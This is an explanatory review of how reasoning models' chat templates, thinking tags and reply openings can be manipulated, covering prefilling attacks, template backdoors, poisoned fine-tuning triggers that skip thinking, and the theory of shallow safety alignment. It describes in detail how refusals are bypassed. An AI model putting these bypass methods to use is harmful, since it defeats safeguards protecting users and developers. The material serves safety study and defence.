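# Defences against template and delimiter manipulation in reasoning models, and the limits of shallow safety alignment

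## Chat templates, thinking tags and how they can be altered

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its thinking before its final answer. DeepSeek-R1 is a well-known example. Thinking tags mark where the thinking starts and stops in the text. People other than the developer can often alter these tags, and many reasoning models then answer immediately, without thinking. Many models also carry out requests they would otherwise refuse if someone alters the opening words of their reply.

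In *To Think or Not to Think* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues named the first weakness the "unthinking vulnerability" and proposed a partial defence called thinking recovery alignment, which fine-tunes a model on examples that skip the thinking at first and then reopen it. They took the idea from research on shallow safety alignment, where safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its output. Both weaknesses come from how language models produce text.

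### Tokens and chat templates

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁, the model computes the probability P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) for every vocabulary entry as the next token. The software around the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the model's turn. The calculation doesn't record where earlier tokens came from, so a token inserted by hand affects what follows exactly as it would if the model had generated it.

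Developers make a chat model by training a base model on a huge body of text and then fine-tuning it on conversations. The result still only continues a sequence of tokens, as explained in *Chat templates* by Hugging Face, which runs the largest platform for sharing open models. A chat template therefore turns the conversation into one sequence. It takes a list of messages, each with a role such as user or assistant, and joins them with markers that show where each message begins and ends. Many of the markers are special tokens, vocabulary entries reserved for the template and distinct from ordinary text that looks the same. At the end, the template usually adds a generation prompt, a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

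Templates differ from model to model. Hugging Face describes two chat models built from the same base model that use different markers; each would perform far worse with the other's. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the template as a small program, with conditions and loops, that runs at every call before the model receives anything. One popular file format stores the template in the same file as the weights, the numbers set during training. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million files in that format, containing 3,130 distinct templates.

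### Thinking tags and the training behind them

In this section, x is the user's message, S is the tag that starts the thinking, t is the thinking itself, E is the tag that ends it, and y is the final answer. A normal reply is S t E y, and a reply that skips the thinking is S E y, with nothing between the tags. "Thinking" here means only the text t, regardless of what the model computes internally as it writes.

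The tags let an application hide t from the user and let a developer score t and y separately during training. Some models write S themselves, while others get it from the template. When DeepSeek-R1 first came out, its template ended with the marker for the assistant's turn, and the model wrote S. Zhu and colleagues report that DeepSeek changed the template a week later to include S, so that every reply began inside the thinking.

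A model learns this format largely through supervised fine-tuning. Each training example pairs a prompt with a model reply, and training adjusts the weights so that the reply becomes more probable, token by token. If the reply consists of the tokens r₁, …, rₘ, the quantity to make small is

−[log P(r₁ | x) + log P(r₂ | x, r₁) + … + log P(rₘ | x, r₁, …, rₘ₋₁)].

Every term depends on the correct reply up to that point. Training therefore teaches the model to continue from good beginnings, and if the examples contain no bad beginnings, it doesn't teach the model to recover from one.

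In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 harmful prompts, had DeepSeek-R1 write four replies to each, and discarded those with empty thinking. They fine-tuned a small model with no reasoning ability on the roughly 3,600 remaining examples. In one, a question about stealing wallets is followed by thinking and then a refusal. The examples did not all have to be perfectly safe, because this stage was meant to teach the structure. The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and training strengthens those that score well. Kim and colleagues multiplied the score for safety or helpfulness by a format score, which was 1 if both tags appeared in the right order and 0 otherwise, so a reply without its tags scored 0 however safe it was. The format score did not depend on what was between the tags, so empty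 thinking would pass.

### Who can alter the text

What an attacker can do to the sequence x S t E y depends on which part of the system the attacker controls.

Many developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who runs a copy can change anything. They can edit the template so that it places an empty pair of thinking tags before the reply, which is the edit Zhu and colleagues used to demonstrate the vulnerability. They can also write the start of the reply, retrain the model, or switch off any filters around it.

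The template may also have been edited by someone the person running the model doesn't know. As Fogel and colleagues point out, developers tend to publish full-size weights, and volunteers repackage these into the smaller files that most people download. A repackager can change the template without changing the weights. Fogel and colleagues built templates that added a hidden instruction only when the user's message contained a chosen phrase. Across eighteen models, the hidden instruction cut average factual accuracy from 90% to 15%. The altered files passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face.

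**An interface caller** sends requests to a model that a company runs on its own servers. The caller can't change the template or the weights, but some providers allow prefilling, in which the caller writes the beginning of the model's reply. Normally, the first token of the reply comes from P(· | x). With prefilling, the caller fixes the tokens r₁, …, rₖ, and the first token that the model chooses comes from P(· | x, r₁, …, rₖ) (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*). If the fixed tokens read like the start of a willing answer, a refusal becomes less probable. *INSEP* (2026), a paper on protecting refusals in models with public weights, lists prefilling among the attacks to defend against and notes that it doesn't involve editing the weights.

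Prefilling has many innocent uses. For example, a programmer who wants an answer in a particular data format can supply its first characters. But prefilling a reasoning model can also affect its thinking. In Hugging Face's software, prefilling the answer closes the thinking block before generation starts, while prefilling the thinking leaves the block open.

Providers differ in how much of this they still let callers do, and their restrictions have been changing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to recommend prefilling to control format and skip preambles, though never with its extended thinking mode. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, always think and reject a prefilled reply with an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). In October Anthropic warned that prefilling can also fail on the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Callers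 cannot switch off thinking on Claude Opus 5.5 either, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* adds that the model's thinking blocks are tied to the conversation that produced them. Anthropic sends callers these blocks encrypted, and on affected accounts a request fails if the caller changes the text before a block and then sends that block back. These restrictions protect only models behind an interface. Anyone who runs published weights can prefill freely, and Struppek and colleagues found in February 2026 that several providers' interfaces also supported prefilling.

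**A user** can only send text, which the template puts in the place of x. Much of the work on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse) assumes the attacker has only this access. Zhu and colleagues searched for short strings of tokens that, when added to the end of a question, lead the model itself to write S E and go straight to the answer. In their tests, simply asking the model to answer without thinking hardly ever had this effect. The search requires access to a model's internals, but strings found on related open models often worked on a target whose internals the search had not used. Anyone who has such a string needs only text access to use it.

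**A data supplier** works earlier, on the examples that a developer will use for fine-tuning. By adding poisoned examples, the supplier can plant a backdoor, which *BadTemplate* (2026) defines as attacker-chosen behaviour that appears only when a trigger is in the input. Zhu and colleagues made a training set of 400 examples. In 60% of them x led to S t E y as usual; in the other 40% a trigger followed x, and the reply was S E y. Models fine-tuned on this mixture went on thinking about ordinary questions and stopped when the trigger appeared. An earlier version of *To Think or Not to Think* raised the possibility that attackers might pass off backdoored copies as improved versions of a popular model. (Fogel and colleagues also call their altered templates backdoors. The difference matters for defence, because restoring the original template removes theirs, while a trained-in backdoor stays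 in the weights.)

### Skipped thinking and harmful output

Studies of these manipulations measure two outcomes: whether the model skipped its thinking and whether it produced harmful output. Each sometimes occurs without the other, so skipped thinking is not simply a milder form of harmful output or its cause.

When a model skips its thinking on a mathematics problem, it answers quickly but is more often wrong. On a dangerous request, a model can skip its thinking and still refuse. Zhu and colleagues relied on this to use the vulnerability as a defence. A second, smaller model monitored the request and the thinking so far, and ended the thinking when it classified either as risky. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model they tested gave harmful output for 81.47% of prompts without this monitor and 1.92% with it. Refusals rose from 31.31% to 84.66%. These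 results do not show that less thinking is safer in general, because the monitor ended the thinking only when it flagged a risk.

The reverse also happens. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the thinking itself, several reasoning models wrote harmful material at length between S and E, then refused in the final answer. When they inserted E early to bypass the thinking, some recent Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, mostly generated thinking despite the tag and still produced harmful text.

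Studies differ on whether a harmful t followed by a refusal in y counts as a success for the attacker. Struppek and colleagues counted it as one because the material was detailed and well organised and the attacker could read it. Kim and colleagues scored only the text after E whenever that tag was present, so they would have counted the same reply as safe. The second rule is closer to what a user would see in an application that hides the thinking, but someone running the weights at home can read both t and y.

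### What an attack success rate measures

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. Zhu and colleagues use the term for skipped thinking in one set of experiments and for harmful output in another, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing which effect it counts.

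The number of attempts matters as well. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out a common version of the rate for n requests with up to K tries each:

attack success rate = (number of requests for which at least one try succeeds) / n.

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. An attack that works 1% of the time per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries.

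The choice of judge can make an even larger difference. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and in 2.7% when a language model checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 replies only translated the request back into English. Phrase lists can also overcount refusals. Zhu and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase on their list, which included single words such as "illegal", and used a separate classifier to detect harm. Some replies counted as both, so refusals and harmful outputs for their smallest model, before the monitor was added, could add up to more than 100%.

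*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) sets two conditions for meaningfully comparing attack success rates. The quantities behind the rates must be worth comparing, and each rate must validly measure its quantity. The rate at which a model skips thinking on mathematics problems and the rate at which it produces harmful output on dangerous requests fail the first condition, even if both are measured perfectly.

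## What shallow safety alignment is and how it is measured

Prefilling the first few tokens of a model's reply often prevents a refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) attribute this to shallow safety alignment, in which training changes the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. They call alignment deep if the model can recover after its reply has started harmfully.

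Suppose x is a harmful request and h₁, …, hₘ are the tokens of a harmful reply. The probability that a model writes the whole reply is a product:

P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ | x, h₁) × … × P(hₘ | x, h₁, …, hₘ₋₁).

Training can make this product tiny by shrinking only one factor. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which P(h₁ | x) is 0 and every later factor is 1. Such a model never writes the harmful reply unaided, so it passes any test that only sends it requests. But anyone who supplies h₁ gets the rest of the reply with certainty.

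Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turned the idea into a formal definition with two conditions. Let y₁, …, yₜ be the part of a reply already written, P_data the distribution of replies in the safety training data, and P_base and P_aligned the model's next-token distributions before and after training. Alignment is shallow if, for small ε₁ and ε₂, there are positions t₁ ≤ t₂ such that

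- KL(P_data ‖ P_aligned) < ε₁ for 0 ≤ t < t₁, and
- ‖P_aligned − P_base‖ < ε₂ for t > t₂.

KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. So the model closely matches its training target early in the reply and is almost the same as the base model later on. Lyu and colleagues conclude that a harmful opening longer than t₂ should lead to a harmful continuation. *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter definition, in which the trained model's probabilities roughly match the base model's after some position T₀.

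The formal definition sets no upper limit on t₂, so, read literally, it covers both a model whose safety training reaches three tokens into the reply and one whose training reaches three hundred. Calling a model shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense also requires deciding how many tokens count as "a few", and they don't give a number.

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) use "shallow" differently in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, to mean that a model refuses by recognising surface features of a request, without working out why it is harmful. They located the attention heads (small components inside each layer) that best predicted whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, and switched off the top tenth of those in the first eleven layers. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity could then tell true from false answers only at about chance level, but still told safe from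 unsafe answers almost perfectly. This result concerns what a refusal is based on, whereas Qi and colleagues' claim concerns where in the output training has had its effect. A model could be shallow in one sense and not the other. From here on, "shallow" has Qi and colleagues' meaning.

### Per-token KL divergence

For two distributions P and Q over the next token, the KL divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v)),

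where the sum runs over every entry v in the vocabulary. It is zero when P and Q are identical, and it becomes large when P gives high probability to tokens that Q makes unlikely. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result.

To measure depth, Qi and colleagues gave the aligned model and its base model the same harmful request and the same harmful reply, and compared their predictions at each position k:

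KL(P_aligned(· | x, h₁, …, hₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, h₁, …, hₖ₋₁)).

A low value at position 50 means that after 49 tokens of harmful text, safety training has made little difference to what the model writes next.

A made-up example with three possible tokens shows how this works. At position 1, neither model has reply text in its input. At position 2, the input to both models includes the complying token as the start of the reply.

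| Next token | Base, position 1 | Aligned, position 1 | Base, position 2 | Aligned, position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Complying | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

With natural logarithms, the divergence at position 1 is

0.95 log(0.95/0.10) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.80) + 0.04 log(0.04/0.10) ≈ 2.06,

and at position 2 it is

0.05 log(0.05/0.02) + 0.86 log(0.86/0.90) + 0.09 log(0.09/0.08) ≈ 0.017.

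The first value is about 120 times the second. Without prefilling, the aligned model complies at both positions with probability 0.01 × 0.86, or less than 1%. If a caller prefills the complying token at position 1, the probability of complying at position 2 is 86%.

KL divergence measures only the size of a change, so fine-tuning a model to use a different layout would raise it too. Qi and colleagues therefore also tested how the models behaved.

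### The measurements from 2024

Qi and colleagues studied the base and aligned versions of two small and now old models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Their benchmark, HEx-PHI, has 330 harmful instructions in eleven categories, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply was harmful.

The aligned Llama model began its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions, and the aligned Gemma model began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then prefilled refusal openings in the replies of the base models, which had no safety training. Without prefilling, the Llama base model gave harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions. Prefilling "I apologize" reduced this to 14.4%, and "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced it to 2.1%. The longer opening reduced the Gemma base model's harmful output from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have learned from ordinary text that a refusal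 usually continues as a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its visible effect just by making such openings likely.

This shows only that the shortcut is available. To test whether the models had learned it during training, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to all 330 instructions, then computed the per-token KL divergence along those answers. In both model families, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

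They used the same answers for prefilling. The aligned model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, gave almost no harmful output when it wrote its own opening. With 5 harmful tokens prefilled, the attack success rate was 42.1%. It rose to 51.5% with 10 tokens, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, as one would expect if the protection lay in the opening. But even with 40 tokens, 43% of the replies were not judged harmful, so the model was some way from the extreme case in which every later factor is 1.

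For a different kind of evidence, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama model on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The share of test instructions that drew harmful output rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two gradient steps (updates of the weights), 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. At the start of fine-tuning, the first few tokens had the largest losses and gradients, and the model's probabilities then changed most at those positions.

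If the first tokens carry most of the safety behaviour, then protecting them during fine-tuning should preserve most of it. Qi and colleagues tested this by multiplying each token's contribution to the gradient by a weight:

wₜ = 2σ(βₜ [log P_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log P_new(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), P_new is the model during fine-tuning, and βₜ controls how strongly position t is protected. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as fine-tuning makes a training token more likely than it was under the original model. They set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. If a token becomes ten times as likely, its weight drops to about 0.02 with βₜ = 2, which nearly stops learning on that token, but only to about 0.89 with βₜ = 0.1.

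After ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful examples, Llama gave harmful output for 88.9% of instructions in this experiment. With the first five tokens protected, the rate was 4.6%. For Gemma, the rate was 81.6% without the protection and 1.9% with it. Harmless training data could also weaken Llama's refusals. Fine-tuning it to summarise dialogues raised its rate of harmful output from 1.5% to 23.4%, but only to 3.2% with the protection. Gemma's rate hardly changed after fine-tuning on the same dialogues.

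The protection experiment is stronger evidence than the KL curves because it changes the supposed cause and measures the effect. However, the model writes its own opening in these tests. It could pass them even if training had taught it, at the less protected positions, to continue a harmful reply that someone else began.

### From shallowness to fragility

The argument that shallow alignment makes a model fragile has three premises and a conclusion:

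1. Safety training changes mainly the first few output tokens.
2. Something other than the model can set those tokens.
3. The model continues what it finds.
4. So the refusal is lost.

Shallow safety alignment offers a common explanation for several attacks that look unrelated. Prefilling sets the opening of the response directly. Some attackers instead use a computer to search for a string that, when added to the end of a request, makes a compliant opening as likely as possible. Qi and colleagues point out that these searches usually optimise only the opening, and harmful content tends to follow. With altered sampling settings and enough tries, the model will also sometimes produce an opening that isn't a refusal by chance. By varying these settings, Qi and colleagues got harmful output from the aligned Llama model on 54.9% of HEx-PHI instructions.

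Lyu and colleagues measured the tendency to continue, which they call autoregressive consistency, on two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model 256 harmful requests with both a refusal and a harmful reply, and recorded the probability it assigned to each actual next token. For refusals and harmful replies alike, this probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5, which is high for open-ended text but well short of certainty. This suggests that the refusal is often lost, as the prefilling results also show. They also use autoregressive consistency to explain why training concentrates on early tokens.

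A developer could defeat the argument by making any one of its premises false. Anthropic does not accept prefilled replies on recent Claude models, in an attempt to stop callers from controlling how a reply begins. Qi and colleagues tried to extend the effect of training further into the reply by using examples that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal.

### Whether training still changes mainly the first tokens

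Measuring shallowness directly requires the probabilities of both the aligned model and its base model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish these for their leading models, so most of the evidence on models from 2025 and 2026 is less direct.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest recent equivalent to the 2024 KL curves. The researchers compared Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model released in 2025, with a copy that was also given instructions to be safe. They measured the divergence between the two models' predictions on 500 harmful replies that the model had written. The divergence jumped within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was especially large at words that open a willing answer and at formatting marks such as those for a title. Because neither copy was a base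 model, the comparison shows where a safety instruction changes the model's predictions, but not where the developer's safety training had changed them.

A second study, *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), classifies requests as harmful or harmless using only the model's probabilities for the first output token. Average accuracy was 68% on the base model Gemma-7B, 94% on its instruction-tuned version and 96% on the newer Gemma-3-4B-it. So instruction tuning, which includes safety training, strongly affects the first token's probabilities. This fits the part of Lyu and colleagues' definition about early tokens, but testing the part about later tokens requires evidence from further into the reply.

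When Fang and colleagues prefilled the responses of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, with harmful tokens, they got harmful output for 81.5% of prompts with 10 tokens, 78.8% with 20 and 68.5% with 40. These rates are higher than those for the older Llama model, but they fall as the prefilled text gets longer, so a longer harmful opening isn't always more effective.

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested newer models with much longer openings. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, prefilled the first part of each answer, and looked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10% with 25 tokens prefilled. The models included OpenAI's gpt-oss, released with public weights in August 2025. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude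 Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but was below 25% after 100 tokens.

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, testing 32 open models. For each request, they wrote a short passage that read like a model starting to think about how to comply. They put it either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. In the user's message, the passage raised average harmful output by 5.0 percentage points with thinking off and 2.8 points with thinking on. At the start of the reply, the increases were 41.4 and 34.6 points. The passage was the same in both places, so its content alone can't account for the difference. The models refused far less reliably when the harmful encouragement appeared to be their own words than when it came from the user.

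There were clear exceptions. The larger gpt-oss model gave no harmful output on AdvBench with thinking on, even after the strongest openings, but its rate of harmful output reached 35.2% with thinking off. Among commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose only from 1.92% to 3.46%, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 1.54% to 75.77%.

The gpt-oss results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, but the tests were quite different. Li and colleagues used openings that imitated a model planning to comply, and a classifier checked both the thinking and the answer for harmful content. Zhang and colleagues inserted text from actual harmful answers, and a reply passed only if it contained a recognisable refusal phrase within 50 tokens. A model that stopped complying later, or without using such a phrase, would have failed.

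On this evidence, many open models from 2025 still behave as if their safety training were shallow, though this is no longer a safe assumption about every aligned model. Low rates after a short opening don't prove that training is deep. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, did better than most models with openings of moderate length but failed with longer ones.

The notion is also harder to apply to reasoning models, whose output is S t E y. The "first few tokens" could mean the start of the thinking t or the start of the final answer y, and training may affect the two differently. Some recent methods also place the decision to refuse later in the output. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model to assess a request, identify any harmful intent and explain its judgement before refusing and suggesting something safer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports a related design in which the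 model differs substantially from its base model throughout the reply. For models trained in these ways, Qi and colleagues' first premise may be false.

A model with shallow alignment may still represent internally that a reply is harmful. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply, many models began to refuse again. Claude Sonnet 4 did so more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. In open models, a simple classifier using the internal activity at those markers distinguished harmful from harmless replies with over 99.5% accuracy. "Shallow" therefore describes what a model is likely to write next, and its internal activity can contain much more information about harm than its output shows.

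### Who can still set the first tokens

The second premise still holds for models with public weights, but less often for models behind an interface. Anthropic began withdrawing prefilling before Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By April 2026, Claude 4.6 and later models no longer supported it, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) by Agno, which makes software for building AI agents. Conversations ending in an assistant message were failing, so Agno had to change its software to add a user message at the end.

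Other companies were more permissive when Li and colleagues ran their tests. DeepSeek let callers write the start of a reply, which raised the rate of harmful output from DeepSeek V3.2 on AdvBench from 1.73% to 59.62%. With a second option, designed for filling in missing text, the rate was 93.46%.

Li and colleagues also sent GPT-5.2 an assistant message containing their opening, and its rate of harmful output stayed at 0.19%. This is only weak evidence that its alignment is deep, because an interface can treat such a message as an earlier, finished turn. The model then starts a fresh reply, whose first tokens the caller has not set. The result does show that this route failed, which is what matters to someone running the service.

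Blocking prefilling does not prevent attacks that need only a text prompt. In a separate test on eight open models, Li and colleagues compared 56 jailbreak techniques. The most effective included strings found by search, of the kind that Qi and colleagues connect with shallow alignment, and prompts that tell the model which words to begin with or forbid the usual words of refusal. In these cases the model writes the opening of its response, but the user has largely determined what it will be.

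## Why safety training concentrates on the first tokens

Safety training changes a model mainly over the first few tokens of a response, even though a refusal can run to hundreds of tokens and supervised fine-tuning weights them all equally in its loss. Researchers have looked for the cause in what the training data leave out, how predictable later tokens already are, and how gradients behave over long sequences.

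### Missing examples and missing penalties

Qi and colleagues argue that nothing in ordinary safety training rewards a model for staying safe beyond the first few tokens of a reply. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates replies written by people, and people don't naturally write a reply that begins to give harmful instructions and then refuses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training rewards or penalises replies that the model generates. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises it for continuing one.

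Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, put a version of this argument into mathematical form. Let Harm(y) be a score from 0 to 1 for a complete reply y, and let hₜ be the expected score once the first t tokens are known. Training minimises

λ E[Harm(y)] + KL(P_new ‖ P_base),

where λ sets the weight on avoiding harm and the second term keeps the model close to its base. Young proved that position t contributes to the gradient of expected harm only as far as the choice of token there changes hₜ. The quantity that measures this is the harm information,

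Iₜ = E[Var(hₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)],

and the gradient at position t is at most proportional to its square root.

For example, suppose that a refusing first token always leads to a harmless reply. After a complying first token, the second token decides the outcome, with a 90% chance of harm. Then I₂ equals the probability of complying × 0.9 × 0.1. If the model complies 80% of the time, I₂ is 0.072. If training cuts the compliance rate to 1%, I₂ falls to 0.0009, even though a complying first token still leads to harm 90% of the time.

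Young concludes that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well the optimisation works. The strict form of the theorem assumes that the first k tokens fully determine whether a reply is harmful, in which case later positions receive no gradient. Real replies don't always meet this condition. Llama-2-7B-Chat often avoided harmful output even after 40 prefilled tokens, so some gradient should reach later positions, though it may be very weak.

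Preference data may add to the problem. A separate group, Qi, Qiu and colleagues, found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the difference between preferred and rejected replies often lies in their early tokens. This finding concerns preference data in general, not refusals specifically.

The argument from missing data is less complete for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. Given a harmful request x, a refusal r and a harmful reply h, the DPO loss is

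−log σ(β[log(P_new(r | x) / P_base(r | x)) − log(P_new(h | x) / P_base(h | x))]),

where σ is the logistic function and β is a positive constant. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable, and the harmful reply less probable, relative to the base model. DPO therefore does use complete harmful replies, and its gradient acts on all their tokens. The pairs still contain no refusal that follows a harmful start, but one might expect the later harmful tokens to become much less likely.

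### Why predictable tokens teach little

Lyu and colleagues offer a reason why later tokens have little effect even when the data includes them. They start from autoregressive consistency. In its exact form, this means that for any ε > 0 there is a position t_c after which the base model gives every actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. It applies to both refusals and harmful replies.

A model first computes a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function then turns the logits zᵥ into probabilities:

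P(v) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ).

If the correct token has probability p, its loss is −log p. The derivative of this loss with respect to the token's logit is p − 1, so the gradient has size 1 − p. If the first token of a refusal has p = 0.05, its gradient has size 0.95. A later token with p = 0.99 has a gradient of size 0.01, 95 times smaller, because the model already predicts it almost perfectly.

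Lyu and colleagues extend this idea to the model's weights in four steps:

1. The softmax Jacobian A is the matrix of derivatives of every probability with respect to every logit. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, satisfies ‖A‖² ≤ 1 − p². If p > 1 − ε, then ‖A‖² < 2ε.
2. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probabilities with respect to the weights is A multiplied by the gradient of the logits. If the latter has norm at most C, the former has norm below C√(2ε).
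3. The gradient of −log p is the gradient of p divided by −p, so its norm is below C√(2ε)/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.01, this is about 0.14C.
4. A small update therefore barely changes the late probabilities. They remain close to 1, with a slightly larger ε, and the argument applies again to the next update.

For DPO, the bound covers the tokens of both replies. If the base model gives a late harmful token a probability of 0.99, its logit gradient is only 0.01 before DPO's own scaling, so training lowers its probability very slowly at first. DPO multiplies the gradient at every position by a common factor, which shrinks as the model learns to separate the two replies. If the first tokens alone separate them, the gradient shrinks for all the later tokens too.

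The theorem covers a fixed number of gradient-descent steps with either supervised fine-tuning or DPO. If certain derivatives stay bounded and the learning rate is small enough, gradients at late positions remain of order √ε, and the model's predictions there end within a chosen distance ε₂ of the base model's. This proves the second condition in the formal definition of shallow alignment. Lyu and colleagues assume the first condition, which is that training succeeds at the early positions.

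### What the theorem says at a probability of 0.5

The theorem needs late probabilities near 1, but Lyu and colleagues measured about 0.5. They describe their measurements as support for a "soft analogue" of the assumption rather than verification of its exact form, since many different words can continue a reply equally well.

At 0.5 the bounds become too loose to be useful. Setting ε = 0.5 in the first step gives ‖A‖ < 1. Yet no softmax Jacobian has a Frobenius norm above 0.5, whatever the probabilities. To see this, write S₂ for the sum of the squared probabilities and S₃ for the sum of their cubes. Then

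‖A‖² = S₂ − 2S₃ + S₂² ≤ S₂ − S₂² ≤ 1/4,

because S₃ is never smaller than S₂². The bound √(2ε) therefore says something new only if ε is below 0.125, which means that late tokens must have probabilities above 0.875.

The learning-rate condition has a similar problem. It limits how far the weights can move in total to (√(ε + ε₂) − √ε)/α, where α is at least C/√2. For ε = 0.5 and ε₂ = 0.01, that distance is less than 0.01/C. Since ‖A‖ never exceeds 0.5, the predictions at any position whose logits obey the same bound C, including the first token, can change by at most 0.005. The theorem is still true, but it no longer explains why early and late positions should differ.

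The gradient on the correct token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. At p = 0.5 the gradient is 0.5, about half the 0.95 of a first token with p = 0.05. Because 1 − p is linear in p, tokens with an average p of 0.5 have an average gradient of 0.5, even if some are near-certain and others are surprising.

A long refusal also has far more late tokens than early ones. The gradients of five early tokens at p = 0.05 add up to 4.75. The gradients of a hundred late tokens add up to 1 if p = 0.99, but to 50 if p = 0.5. These sums don't measure the actual update, because gradients at different positions can partly cancel when they act on the same weights. But they show that the early tokens needn't dominate overall if the difference per token is moderate.

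Predictability therefore explains why the model should learn each early token faster, but at the measured probabilities it doesn't explain why later tokens should hardly change. The explanation is even weaker for DPO, because the gradient on a harmful token grows as training lowers the token's probability p, from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.8 at p = 0.2. These figures leave out a factor common to all tokens, which shrinks as training succeeds.

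In supervised fine-tuning, however, even large gradients on later tokens would mostly train the model to word the rest of a refusal. They wouldn't train it to abandon a harmful reply, because the data contains no harmful replies. The missing examples can explain why the model fails to recover, whether or not the gradients on later tokens are tiny.

Qi and colleagues found large gradients on the first tokens when fine-tuning an aligned model on harmful answers. The formula 1 − p predicts this, since an aligned model assigns a very low probability to a harmful opening. But the result shows how fine-tuning undoes safety training, which may differ from how safety training works in the first place. Measuring gradients directly during safety training would help explain why it concentrates on the first tokens.

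### Gradient decay and base-favored tokens

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute shallowness to position itself. They argue that later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilute the gradient as it passes through the model. Early tokens also influence all later predictions, so the parameters that affect them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. The proposed measure is the size of the gradient from the loss at position t,

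GradMag(t) = ‖∂ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / ∂θ‖,

where θ stands for the weights. Bach and colleagues define this quantity but report no measurements of it.

There are reasons to doubt the argument. During fine-tuning, the loss at each position directly trains the prediction at that position, however long the preceding text is. Gradients from later losses do reach the model's activations at earlier positions, but they train those activations to help predict later tokens. Pretraining uses the same kind of loss, so if length alone prevented learning, we would expect base models to predict later tokens worse than the first few, but the base models that Lyu and colleagues tested predicted later tokens better.

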